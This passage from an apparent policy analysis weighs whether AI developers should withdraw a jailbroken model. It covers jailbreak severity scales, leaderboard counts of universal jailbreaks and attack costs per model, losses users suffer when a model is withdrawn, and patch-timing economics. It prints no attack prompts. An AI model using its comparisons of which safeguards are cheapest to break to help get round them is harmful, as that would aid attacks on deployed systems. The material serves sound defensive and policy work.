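Ordinary software security had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used the score alone to decide what to fix first, even though it didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether their own machines were exposed. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a method that takes such factors into account. A developer could likewise treat a CJS grade as one input and separately check which customers have connected the model to something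 dangerous.

Work on a common scale continued in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### A formula that can reverse the ranking

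0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses a formula that gives each technique a score from 0 to 10. The score in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is a weighted sum:

JEF score = 2.5 BV + 1.5 BM + 3 RT + 3 FD

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV ("blast radius") is the number of companies whose models the technique works on, divided by the number of companies tested.
- BM ("model blast radius") is the same fraction for individual models.
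- RT ("retargetability") is the share of the tested subjects, such as illegal drugs or copyrighted text, that the technique works on. If it cannot be moved from one subject to another, RT is 0.
- FD ("fidelity") is the average quality of the answers, scored out of 100 for detail and correctness, then divided by 100.

In 0DIN's example, a technique works on models from 3 of 5 companies, on 7 of 10 models and on 2 of 3 subjects, and the answers average 80% for quality. These results contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points, for a total score of 6.95.

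The formula doesn't measure how much an attacker gains over existing tools or how dangerous the answers are. 0DIN's standard tests include instructions for making a nerve agent and the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, and an accurate copy of the chapter counts towards fidelity in the same way as accurate nerve agent instructions.

The two scales can therefore rank the same two findings in opposite order. Suppose one technique works on ten older models from all five companies and on every subject, with answers averaging 80% for quality, but the hacking help it produces is no better than what free tools provide. Its JEF score is 9.4 (2.5 + 1.5 + 3 + 2.4), but its CJS grade is CJS-0.

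Now suppose a second technique works only on the most capable of the ten models, and only for hacking. With it, the model reliably finds serious flaws that no other tool can find, in many kinds of software. Even with perfect fidelity, the technique's JEF score is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 + 3, or 3.65. On the CJS scale, the technique would get the top score for capability gain and a high score for breadth, and the grader could raise the level further because of the flaws the model had found.

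The formula makes sense for 0DIN, which buys techniques and wants to know which ones threaten the most products. The CJS scale fits the withdrawal decision better, since a developer deciding whether to suspend one model needs to know what attackers would lose if that model were unavailable. But if the JEF score is high, the developer should still warn other companies, whose models may well have the same weakness.

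### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

A developer estimating reach also needs to know how hard it is for an attacker to find a working technique. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading developers, tried to measure this in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested four leading models in July. The researchers gathered 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which could be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together.

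The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. They also estimated the average amount an attacker using their tools would spend to find one such attack by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
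|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the lowest cost was $24, for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower limits. Finding no successful attacks among 1,000 random ones suggests that they are rare, but some may still exist.

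Some models almost certainly have universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues missed, because their leaderboard tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful. The tests found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Yet CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, though OpenAI may have improved the safeguards before the leaderboard tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing days after the leaderboard came out, also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A good leaderboard result shows that a model resists common, ready-made attacks, but a developer should not use it to dismiss a specific vulnerability report.

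The leaderboard is more useful for showing how uneven safeguards are, including between versions of the same model. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.

These differences create a problem for any scale based on capability gain, because one company's weak safeguards could make other companies' jailbreaks look milder. If attackers can get equivalent help from Grok for $58, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less to what they can already do, so it gets a lower grade. The grader can partly avoid this by comparing the quality of the answers as well as the cost of getting them, since a poorly protected model may also be less capable. The leaderboard doesn't provide that comparison because it measures safeguards, not how much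 the answers would help an expert.

FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as new models come out, but the July edition predates the current models from Google and OpenAI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and covers 54 models for chemical and biological weapons. The chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, but they give developers a recent baseline.

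### Who should assign the grade

Developers mostly grade jailbreaks of their own models themselves, often against unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages low severity grades, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. It also makes grades inconsistent, so one company may treat a finding as critical while another barely reacts. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix them. The conflict of interest that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe is real, though FAR.AI might itself gain work from independent grading.

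One proposal is for an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them against a common standard, and alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep the flaw confidential for a limited period while the developers fixed it, and could then publish. The CERT Coordination Center has played this role in software security since 1988, handling reports of flaws that affect many vendors. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process, though developers' participation is still voluntary.

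CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Under this plan, officials in June would have had stronger evidence than a phone call. Both bodies would be independent of the developer, but a dispute between the developer and the administration could still influence their assessments.

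The main argument for letting the developer grade first is speed. The developer has the model, its usage records and the staff who can change the safeguards, so it can often block a technique before an outside body has read the report. No clearinghouse could have completed an assessment within the 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June. Sending a working jailbreak to more people also makes a leak more likely.

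However, independent testing can take hours rather than months if the outside team already has access and expertise, as the UK institute's six-hour result on GPT-5.5 shows. The developer can also block a technique before the grade is final, because a temporary block is easy to undo. It would be sensible for the developer to assign a provisional grade and start the repair immediately, and for an outside team to check the grade whenever the person who reported the flaw disputes it or someone proposes to withdraw the model. To do this within hours, the outside team would need access to the model and an agreed scale before the report arrives.

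## What users lose when a model is withdrawn

A severity grade measures only the danger of leaving a vulnerable model in service. Before withdrawing the model, the developer also has to estimate what its users would lose. Most users have a fallback, so they would lose only the difference between what they can do with the model and what they can do with the fallback, plus the trouble of switching.

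### Estimating the net loss

For a single business customer, the developer can start from a simple sum:

Net loss = people × working days × (daily value of the model − daily value of the fallback) + cost of switching + cost of extra mistakes

Suppose a software company has 40 engineers, a model saves each of them an hour a day, and an hour of their time costs $80. The model is then withdrawn for 12 working days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was. With no replacement, the company loses 40 × 12 × $80, or $38,400. If the engineers can use an older model that saves them 45 minutes a day, each loses only 15 minutes a day, which costs $9,600 over the 12 days. Adapting their tools to the older model takes 60 hours of work and costs another $4,800. The total loss is then $14,400, well under half of the loss without a replacement.

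Mistakes could easily change this result. If the older model misses one serious bug that the newer one would have caught, and the bug costs $25,000 to clean up, the loss rises to $39,400. The company would then have done slightly better with no model, provided its engineers caught the bug themselves.

A developer can count its users from its own records, but it usually can't see what customers do with the model's answers or what fallback they have, so it has to ask its larger customers before a withdrawal is needed. It should also separately count uses where an hour without the model could lead to someone being injured, since an average over millions of users would hide the few customers who have them.

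### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

The best evidence on losing a model for weeks comes from Italy. On March 31, 2023, the country's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until April 28. Three papers use the ban as a natural experiment on software developers. Each measures how developers' work changed in Italy and subtracts the change in nearby countries where developers kept their access. This removes the effect of anything that happened in all the countries at once. The data come from GitHub, a code-sharing website that keeps a dated record of work on public projects.

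Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied just over 8,000 professional developers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that output in Italy, measured by releases (packaged versions of a program that other people can download), fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the country's ChatGPT ban. About 2.4% of the developers published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures, such as the number of code changes, did not fall significantly.

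The effect on releases disappeared after those two days. Meanwhile, Italians searched more for VPNs and used Tor more, both of which can hide a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky think developers probably lost the time getting round the ban. Developers can also easily put off a release for a couple of days, so some of the missing output may have appeared later that week.

The same two economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. The main outcome was whether each developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and the ban had no significant overall effect on this.

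Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Experienced developers closed fewer issues, which are the bug reports and small tasks attached to a project. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily check. It cites an earlier study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

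Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. The total number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4% during the ban, which they present as a 6.4% gain from having access. The fall was 7.9% in the first week, under 1% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for this is weaker.

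Beginners lost the most in this study. The output of the newest quarter of accounts fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, while the output of more experienced developers did not change significantly.

### Why the Italian estimates differ

Much of the gap between 50%, zero and 6.4% comes from what the researchers counted. Releases are rare, so a small change in their number is a large percentage change. A developer who makes five code changes in a day instead of six still counts as active, so a fall in the number of changes can be missed when only daily activity is measured. The studies also covered different periods. Two days mostly capture people's immediate response, while four weeks also include their later adjustments.

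The disagreement about beginners is harder to explain. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed users as less experienced if their accounts dated from 2017 or later, which covered about half their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues used the newest quarter of theirs. A beginner might also work harder for a few days without ChatGPT and then get stuck. But the 2024 paper found similar patterns when it counted actions instead of active days, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement.

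The papers also disagree about what else Italians could use. The 2024 paper describes the rival chatbots Claude and Bard as still accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues are more convincing, because they checked the launch dates and found that Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as a developer types, kept working. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported, and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues treat these figures as similar, and the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if Copilot reduced the loss a little.

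For a withdrawal lasting weeks, the 6.4% figure is the most useful of the three, because it covers a whole month and measures how much work people did. In an eight-hour day it amounts to about half an hour, half of what the engineers in the example lose. Still, ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, and developers mostly asked it questions and pasted in the answers. Many businesses now run models inside their own products and have them carry out long tasks, so they could lose far more in the same four weeks. A VPN would not help them either, because when a developer switches off a model, it is unavailable everywhere.

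### How people work when the help disappears

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary. Several postponed tasks until after the study or accepted lower standards for their work. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. A private English teacher took much longer to prepare materials and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some participants avoided asking colleagues for help because they didn't want to burden them.

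Participants also understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt the results were more their own. But all ten said language models had held back their skills, and a junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug".

The participants had volunteered, knew when the four days would end, and could quit. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. A real withdrawal can come during a busy week, and if it lasts a month, users can't put off all their difficult work until it ends. In one respect, though, the study probably overstates the loss, because participants gave up every language model, while a customer who loses one can often switch to another.

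A 2026 laboratory experiment tested what happens when people lose help they were counting on. The experimenters gave 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest timed reasoning and writing tasks. One group had ChatGPT throughout and another never had it. The experimenters promised it to a third group, then pretended a technical fault had cut it off. These students wrote less and took longer than those who never expected help.

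If this holds up, a company can't estimate its loss from how quickly its staff worked before they had the model, because people who planned a task around AI help may do worse without it than people who planned to work alone. But the results are preliminary, the groups were small, and a laboratory session is too short to show whether people would adapt after a few days.

### What outages can and can't show

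Short outages happen much more often than withdrawals, and they give users a little practice working without a model. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, an internet-testing company, analyzed fault reports that Americans sent to the website Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of reports. Four leading AI services had a combined total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

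These figures measure complaints, so they don't show how long a service was down or how many people could not work. They may also overstate Claude's problems. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, so its "usual number" was probably low, and growth in users alone could have pushed many days over the threshold. ChatGPT had only two days over the threshold, yet it drew about 68,000 reports on one day in December 2025.

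Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, put ChatGPT's downtime at 8 hours and Claude's at 13 hours over the 90 days to early September. The Claude figure evidently excludes the suspension of Fable 5, which fell within the same period and lasted more than 430 hours. A customer who plans from a supplier's downtime record would prepare to lose the model for hours and could lose it for almost three weeks. People can often wait out a short outage, but during a suspension that long, deadlines pass and backlogs grow.

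### Who was affected in June 2026

The Fable 5 suspension did limited immediate damage because the model had been available for only three days, according to Gartner's advice to executives, *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. Few customers can have rebuilt their work around it in that time. The June suspension is therefore little evidence of how much companies would lose if a model they had relied on for a year were withdrawn.

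Security teams had more to lose. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies in the limited preview had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thought the suspension took away some of the short time defenders have to prepare before attackers make full use of such models. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, argued to SC Media that such restrictions bind defenders but not attackers.

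In their open letter, the security professionals objected that defenders had lost the best models, but they also wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could reproduce the behaviour that worried officials, as Nusca reports in *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (2026). If so, defenders had lost rather little for that kind of work, because they could use those models to reproduce the behaviour too.

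Both claims can be true, because defenders may have wanted Mythos to find hard flaws that weaker models miss. Their loss would then depend on how many such flaws they would have found and fixed in those weeks. Gloster and the letter's signatories describe lost opportunities but no particular attacks that got through, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### Telling dependence from convenience

Whether a use is availability-critical depends on how soon harm would begin without the model, whether something else could do the job before then, and whether anyone could undo the harm afterwards, so an important use may not qualify. Cyber defence comes close, at least for a team halfway through finding and fixing serious flaws. A team that was only trying out a new model for three days would mostly have gone back to its old tools. The European Union wants to avoid depending on another government's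 decision. TNW's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that the EU was pushing for guaranteed access to Mythos for cyber defence during the suspension.

What a hospital loses depends on how it uses the model. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters would lose staff time and might send some patients home late. If the model decided which patients a doctor should see first, withdrawing it suddenly could hurt someone within an hour, unless nurses were ready to take over. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals were using Fable 5 in June, but it's unclear from his remark which kind of use this was.

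An emergency call centre could manage for weeks without summaries of finished calls, but it might need a live translation of a caller's words within seconds. Losing a model that answers customers' questions makes a bank's telephone queue longer, while losing one that screens payments for fraud forces the bank to choose between delaying payments and letting them through unchecked. Many banks are legally required to plan for losing a supplier, but a developer shouldn't assume that every customer has a plan.

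### Fallbacks and how they fail

Gartner advises companies to first list every process that uses the missing model and rank the processes by how important they are, how much they do without human supervision, whether their actions can be undone, and how much they depend on that particular model. The company then chooses a fallback for each process, starting at the top. Gartner warns against accepting the supplier's automatic replacement by default, because another model may produce worse answers or handle safety and tools differently. Some processes should stop until the original model returns.

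An older version from the same supplier is usually the easiest replacement. The customer keeps its account, contract and most of its software, and only has to send requests to a different model. In June, for example, a Fable 5 customer could move to Opus 4.8. The customer should run a sample of past work through the older model and compare the answers, since instructions written for the newer model may not work well on it. It should also check whether the older version has the same vulnerability.

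Without such a test, the fallback may fail when it is needed. Suppose the engineers in the earlier example discover only after the withdrawal that the older model can't run their tools, and need three days to fix this. They each lose the full hour on those days, and the company's net loss rises from $14,400 to $21,600. Losses can also continue after the withdrawn model returns. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a software vendor's notice to its customers, warned that tasks moved automatically to Opus 4.8 would stay there until someone switched them back. A company that missed this would keep using the fallback, and bearing the resulting losses, after the withdrawal had ended.

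A second supplier protects against more, including the first supplier's bankruptcy or a government order against it, but takes more preparation. The customer needs a contract, permission to send its data there, and software that translates its requests into the second supplier's format. It also needs enough reserved capacity, because many other customers may be switching at the same time.

Even then, both suppliers can fail at the same time. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages on the same day in September, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Two AI companies may also depend on the same cloud provider, so a customer should check which provider hosts each model. Politics can also restrict both suppliers' models at once. The limits on GPT-5.6 began while Fable 5 was still suspended, so a customer who had planned to switch to OpenAI's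 newest model would probably have had to use GPT-5.5 instead.

A company can also keep its product running in a reduced form. For example, a help service might show relevant articles instead of writing an answer, or reserve a scarce replacement model for urgent cases and queue the rest. This works only if the company knows which parts of its product rely on the model. If a billing program reads a category that the model assigns to each message, switching off the model may also stop billing. The queue also needs a limit, or staff may face weeks of unsorted requests.

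The last resort is for people to do the work themselves, which Gartner calls "failing back" to humans. It may be the right choice where only the most capable model was good enough. But a company that has cut its staff because a model handles most of the work can't rehire them quickly, and those who remain may be out of practice, as the diary study's participants feared they were. A company can only find out how well its staff would manage by having them try. It could switch off the model for an afternoon, have staff do real work without it, and record how much they finish and how many mistakes they make. It would need to repeat the test when the model, the staff or the task changes.

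### When users move to a less safe model

A withdrawal may send users to a model with weaker safeguards than the one withdrawn. People under pressure choose whatever is available and works, and they may not compare safeguards. The differences can be large. In FAR.AI's July tests, Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5. If a company builds a public chatbot on the weaker model, any user can try to exploit its weaker safeguards.

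Staff may also switch to another model without telling their employer. Gloster warned in June that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". Someone might paste company code into a personal account with another supplier, or run an open-weight model that has no classifier in front of it. Nobody at the company would then be checking what the model receives or produces. People quickly look for ways round a ban, as Italians did when they rushed to VPNs in 2023, although they were trying to get back to the same model.

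Users may also check a replacement less carefully. At the end of the experiment with 71 students, the experimenters offered everyone help from a supposedly advanced AI model that gave wrong answers. Students who had unexpectedly lost ChatGPT were more likely to accept those answers. A developer that wants people to switch safely should have a tested replacement ready before withdrawing a model. Anthropic probably kept some customers away from riskier models in June by leaving Opus 4.8 running, because it was the easiest model to switch to.

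## Deciding whether to withdraw the model or keep it running

Once a developer has graded a vulnerability and estimated what its users would lose, it can express the danger and the loss in the same unit, dollars per day, and compare them. This takes four estimates:

- r is the harm per day that the vulnerability adds, beyond what attackers can already do with other tools.
- m is the share of that harm that restrictions would prevent, from 0 to 1.
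- k is the daily cost of the restrictions to users, mainly harmless requests that the model no longer answers.
- c is the users' daily net loss if the developer withdraws the model, allowing for whatever fallback they have.

### The daily comparison

If the model keeps running under restrictions, the harm that still gets through is (1 − m)r, and the restrictions cost k. If the developer withdraws it, the added harm stops and users lose c. The developer should therefore withdraw the model if

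(1 − m)r + k > c

Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawing the model costs $300,000 a day, and that restrictions cost $50,000 a day and prevent 70% of the harm. Let r be the daily harm without restrictions, in thousands of dollars. If r is 400, keeping the model running with restrictions costs 0.3 × 400 + 50, or 170, which is less than 300, so the developer should keep it running. If r is 1,200, keeping it running costs 410, so the developer should withdraw it. The two options cost the same when r is (300 − 50) ÷ 0.3, or about 833.

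There is also a lower threshold, in this case an r of about 71, above which restrictions prevent more harm than they cause. Below it, the developer should leave the model unrestricted while working on a repair. If r was close to zero in June, as Anthropic in effect argued, its new classifier added very little safety in return for its false positives, though it presumably helped to get Fable 5 back into service.

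The result depends heavily on m, which attackers will try to lower. With r at 400, withdrawal becomes the better choice once restrictions prevent less than 37.5% of the harm. Something similar happened with ordinary software in January 2024, when attackers were exploiting flaws in two Ivanti products that give staff remote access to office networks. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), first told federal civilian agencies to apply temporary protections, remove any products that attackers had compromised, and install Ivanti's updates within 48 hours of their release. Twelve days later, it ordered them to disconnect every copy within about two days. According to CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, some attackers had found ways to get past the protections and avoid detection.

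The value of c matters just as much. If customers have a good fallback and c is only 150, the break-even r drops from 833 to 333. A developer that has prepared a replacement can therefore withdraw a model over a smaller danger.

### When the length of the repair matters

The formula leaves out the time the repair takes because it doesn't affect which choice is right. Over T days, the total loss is T × ((1 − m)r + k) if the model keeps running and T × c if it is withdrawn, so T cancels out when the two are compared. A longer repair does increase the loss from making the wrong choice.

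This holds only while the daily rates stay constant. If the technique spreads, r rises. If r starts at 400 and grows by 100 a day, it passes the break-even value after a little over four days. If the repair will be ready in three days, the developer doesn't need to withdraw the model. If it will take two weeks, the developer should keep the model running for four days and then withdraw it.

Growth is rarely so regular. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers as a population that multiplies while defenders find and patch flaws. In one version of the model, the expected number of attacks grows without limit unless attackers multiply more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than defenders patch them. Speeding up the faster of the two defences therefore achieves little. Expected attacks also rise steeply as the attackers' growth rate approaches the slower defence's rate,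 so a small error in an estimated rate can make an unmanageable problem look manageable. A developer that sees a jailbreak spreading about as fast as it can block new variants should treat its estimate of r with suspicion.

Users adapt too, which changes c. Some of their loss is a one-off cost of switching to another model. If r is 1,200, withdrawal saves 110 a day, so it takes about five and a half days to make up for a switching cost of 600. Withdrawal is therefore worthwhile for a two-week repair but not for a two-day one. After the switch, c may fall as customers get used to their fallback, or rise as deadlines pass and work piles up. There was no steady trend in either direction during the Italian ban.

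Repair time also matters when the developer can't undo the harm. Suppose each day of service carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 1.2% over 12 days and about 16% over six months. Someone might accept the first risk but not the second.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. Temporarily withdrawing a model is roughly similar. The developer accepts a loss of c each day and can restore the model once it knows more, but it can't undo the theft of a database or an attacker's discovery of a software flaw. Some users' losses from withdrawal are also irreversible, particularly where availability is critical, and these are a reason to keep the model running.

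### How long a withdrawal keeps attackers behind

For cyberattacks, r also shrinks as other models catch up. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50,000 sources on how well AI systems find, confirm and patch flaws in real software. They rated each system by how much of the work it left to people and how reliable its results were.

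AI agents could do all of these tasks without human help by October 2025, before developers began restricting their strongest models in 2026. Open-weight models matched the scores of closed models on twelve security benchmarks about eight months after the closed models reached them. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. In Anthropic's test on browser software, GLM 5.3 built working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting frontier models delays the spread of these capabilities "by months only".

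This is a strong argument against withdrawing a model permanently because of its hacking skills. By the following year, attackers could probably get the same help from a model that nobody can withdraw, while users would still bear c. The argument is much weaker against withdrawing the model for a few weeks, which is far shorter than an eight-month lead.

The value of those weeks depends on what defenders do with them. In a sample of security advisories that Lbath and colleagues examined, vendors' median time to fix a reported flaw stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026, so eight months is enough for about two rounds of repairs. But software owners are dealing with far more reports. The number of publicly recorded flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Withdrawing a model from everyone also takes it away from the people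 trying to clear this backlog, so c should include the work they lose.

Public records of attacks are of limited use for estimating r. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication, the median time to listing has stayed at two to five days since 2022, so attacks have not visibly sped up. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up with a larger number of serious flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using these models at scale. They also found no measured effect on misuse from identity checks and other access controls, so a developer has little outside evidence for estimating m either.

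### Releasing a patch before anyone has tested it properly

Another choice is to release a quick, unverified patch and keep the model running. The patch may fail to stop the technique, or it may break something users rely on. Researchers have studied a similar problem in ordinary software for more than twenty years.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, weighed two risks that change over time. The risk that a patch is faulty falls as other people install it and report problems, while the risk of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw. Their rule is to install the patch as soon as

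(chance the patch fails × cost of recovering from a failed patch) + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from a break-in

A study of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them, or 18%. Three of the revised patches were also faulty. Half the problems surfaced within about 17 days, but the slowest took 500. The study suggested installing patches either 10 or 30 days after release, based on the shape of the data.

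Later work suggests that 30 days is a long time to wait. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) tested updating policies for five common Windows programs against records of about 350 campaigns by skilled hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. Compared with updating immediately, waiting one month multiplied the odds of a break-in by 4.9, and waiting three months by 9.1. A company that installed only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws needed 12% of all updates and faced about the same odds as one that installed every update after a similar delay. Beattie and colleagues had good data on faulty patches but very little on break-ins, so the newer figures are a better guide to the risk of waiting.

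Companies also have reasons to wait. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which caused widespread disruption, and surveys in which over half of security professionals thought a badly executed patch threatened stability more than a data breach did.

This research doesn't fully apply to a hosted model. A company that waits 10 days to install a patch learns from others who installed it first, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their advice would work less well if everyone followed it. When the developer runs the only copy of a model, nobody else can try the patch first, so the developer learns nothing by waiting unless it runs tests.

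*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) found that writing ordinary software patches faster would not help much, because most of the delay comes from getting them onto people's machines. A developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, so the main delay is building and testing the repair, which makes it tempting to cut the testing short.

Beattie and colleagues also left out the option of switching a service off. In their view, anyone who can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. This is too strict for a foundation model, whose users may cope without it for three weeks but not for a year.

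To add the unverified patch to the earlier example, suppose r is 1,200 and the patch replaces the restrictions. The patch has a 10% chance of breaking the service at a cost of 500 a day, which adds an expected daily cost of 50. If f is the chance that the patch fails to stop the technique, the total expected daily cost is 1,200f + 50. This is lower than the 300 for withdrawal only if f is below about 21%.

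Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Beattie and colleagues found that 18% of the patches they checked had some fault. Those were fixes to ordinary code, and a hurried change to a model's learned behaviour probably fails more often.

Even a short test can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose f is 30% and a full repair will take 12 days. Staying withdrawn for all 12 days gives a loss of 3,600, and releasing the patch immediately and leaving it in place gives an expected loss of 4,920. Now suppose a two-day test would show whether the patch stops the technique. Withdrawing the model for those two days gives a loss of 600. After that, there is a 70% chance of running the patched model for ten days at a loss of 50 a day, and a 30% chance of staying withdrawn for those ten days at 300 a day. The expected total is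 1,850, about half the loss from staying withdrawn throughout.

### When the harm could be catastrophic

The analysis so far treats r as an average. An r of 400 could mean fraud that costs $400,000 every day, or a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a disaster that costs $400 million. Many people would take more precautions against the disaster. In the worst cases, nobody can estimate its probability with any confidence.

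The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two rules for choosing without probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst case. Minimax regret looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which that gap is smallest. Suppose the developer knows only that r is either 0 or 1,200:

| Option | Daily cost if r is 0 | Daily cost if r is 1,200 | Worst case | Greatest regret |
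|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running with restrictions | 50 | 410 | 410 | 110 |
| Withdraw | 300 | 300 | 300 | 250 |

Withdrawing the model is the better choice under maximin, but keeping it running is better under minimax regret. Withdrawal has the lower expected cost only if the probability that r is 1,200 exceeds about 69%.

The rules give the same answer once the bad case is severe enough. If r could be 100,000, maximin and minimax regret both lead to withdrawal, and so does minimising expected cost if the chance of the bad case is above about 0.8%. But no one can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance for an event that has never happened. The case for a precautionary rule is strongest here, because the expected-cost calculation depends on that probability.

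Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives two more reasons for such a rule. People sometimes underestimate how much even a small chance of catastrophe should count, and politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. A company losing customers every hour would presumably be tempted to delay too.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. The first is that probabilities are too vague to use, so it is better to decide as if they were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve more attention in their own right. Once testers have established the probabilities for a withdrawn model, the first reason no longer supports keeping it offline, but the second still might.

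A precautionary rule risks prohibiting almost everything. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Withdrawing a model can leave software flaws undiscovered and push users to less safe models. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, a working jailbreak is easier to picture than the software flaws that defenders would have found if the model had stayed available.

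In June, Anthropic objected on more practical grounds that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. A rule covering only universal jailbreaks might eventually have the same effect, since Anthropic thinks someone will probably find those in the future.

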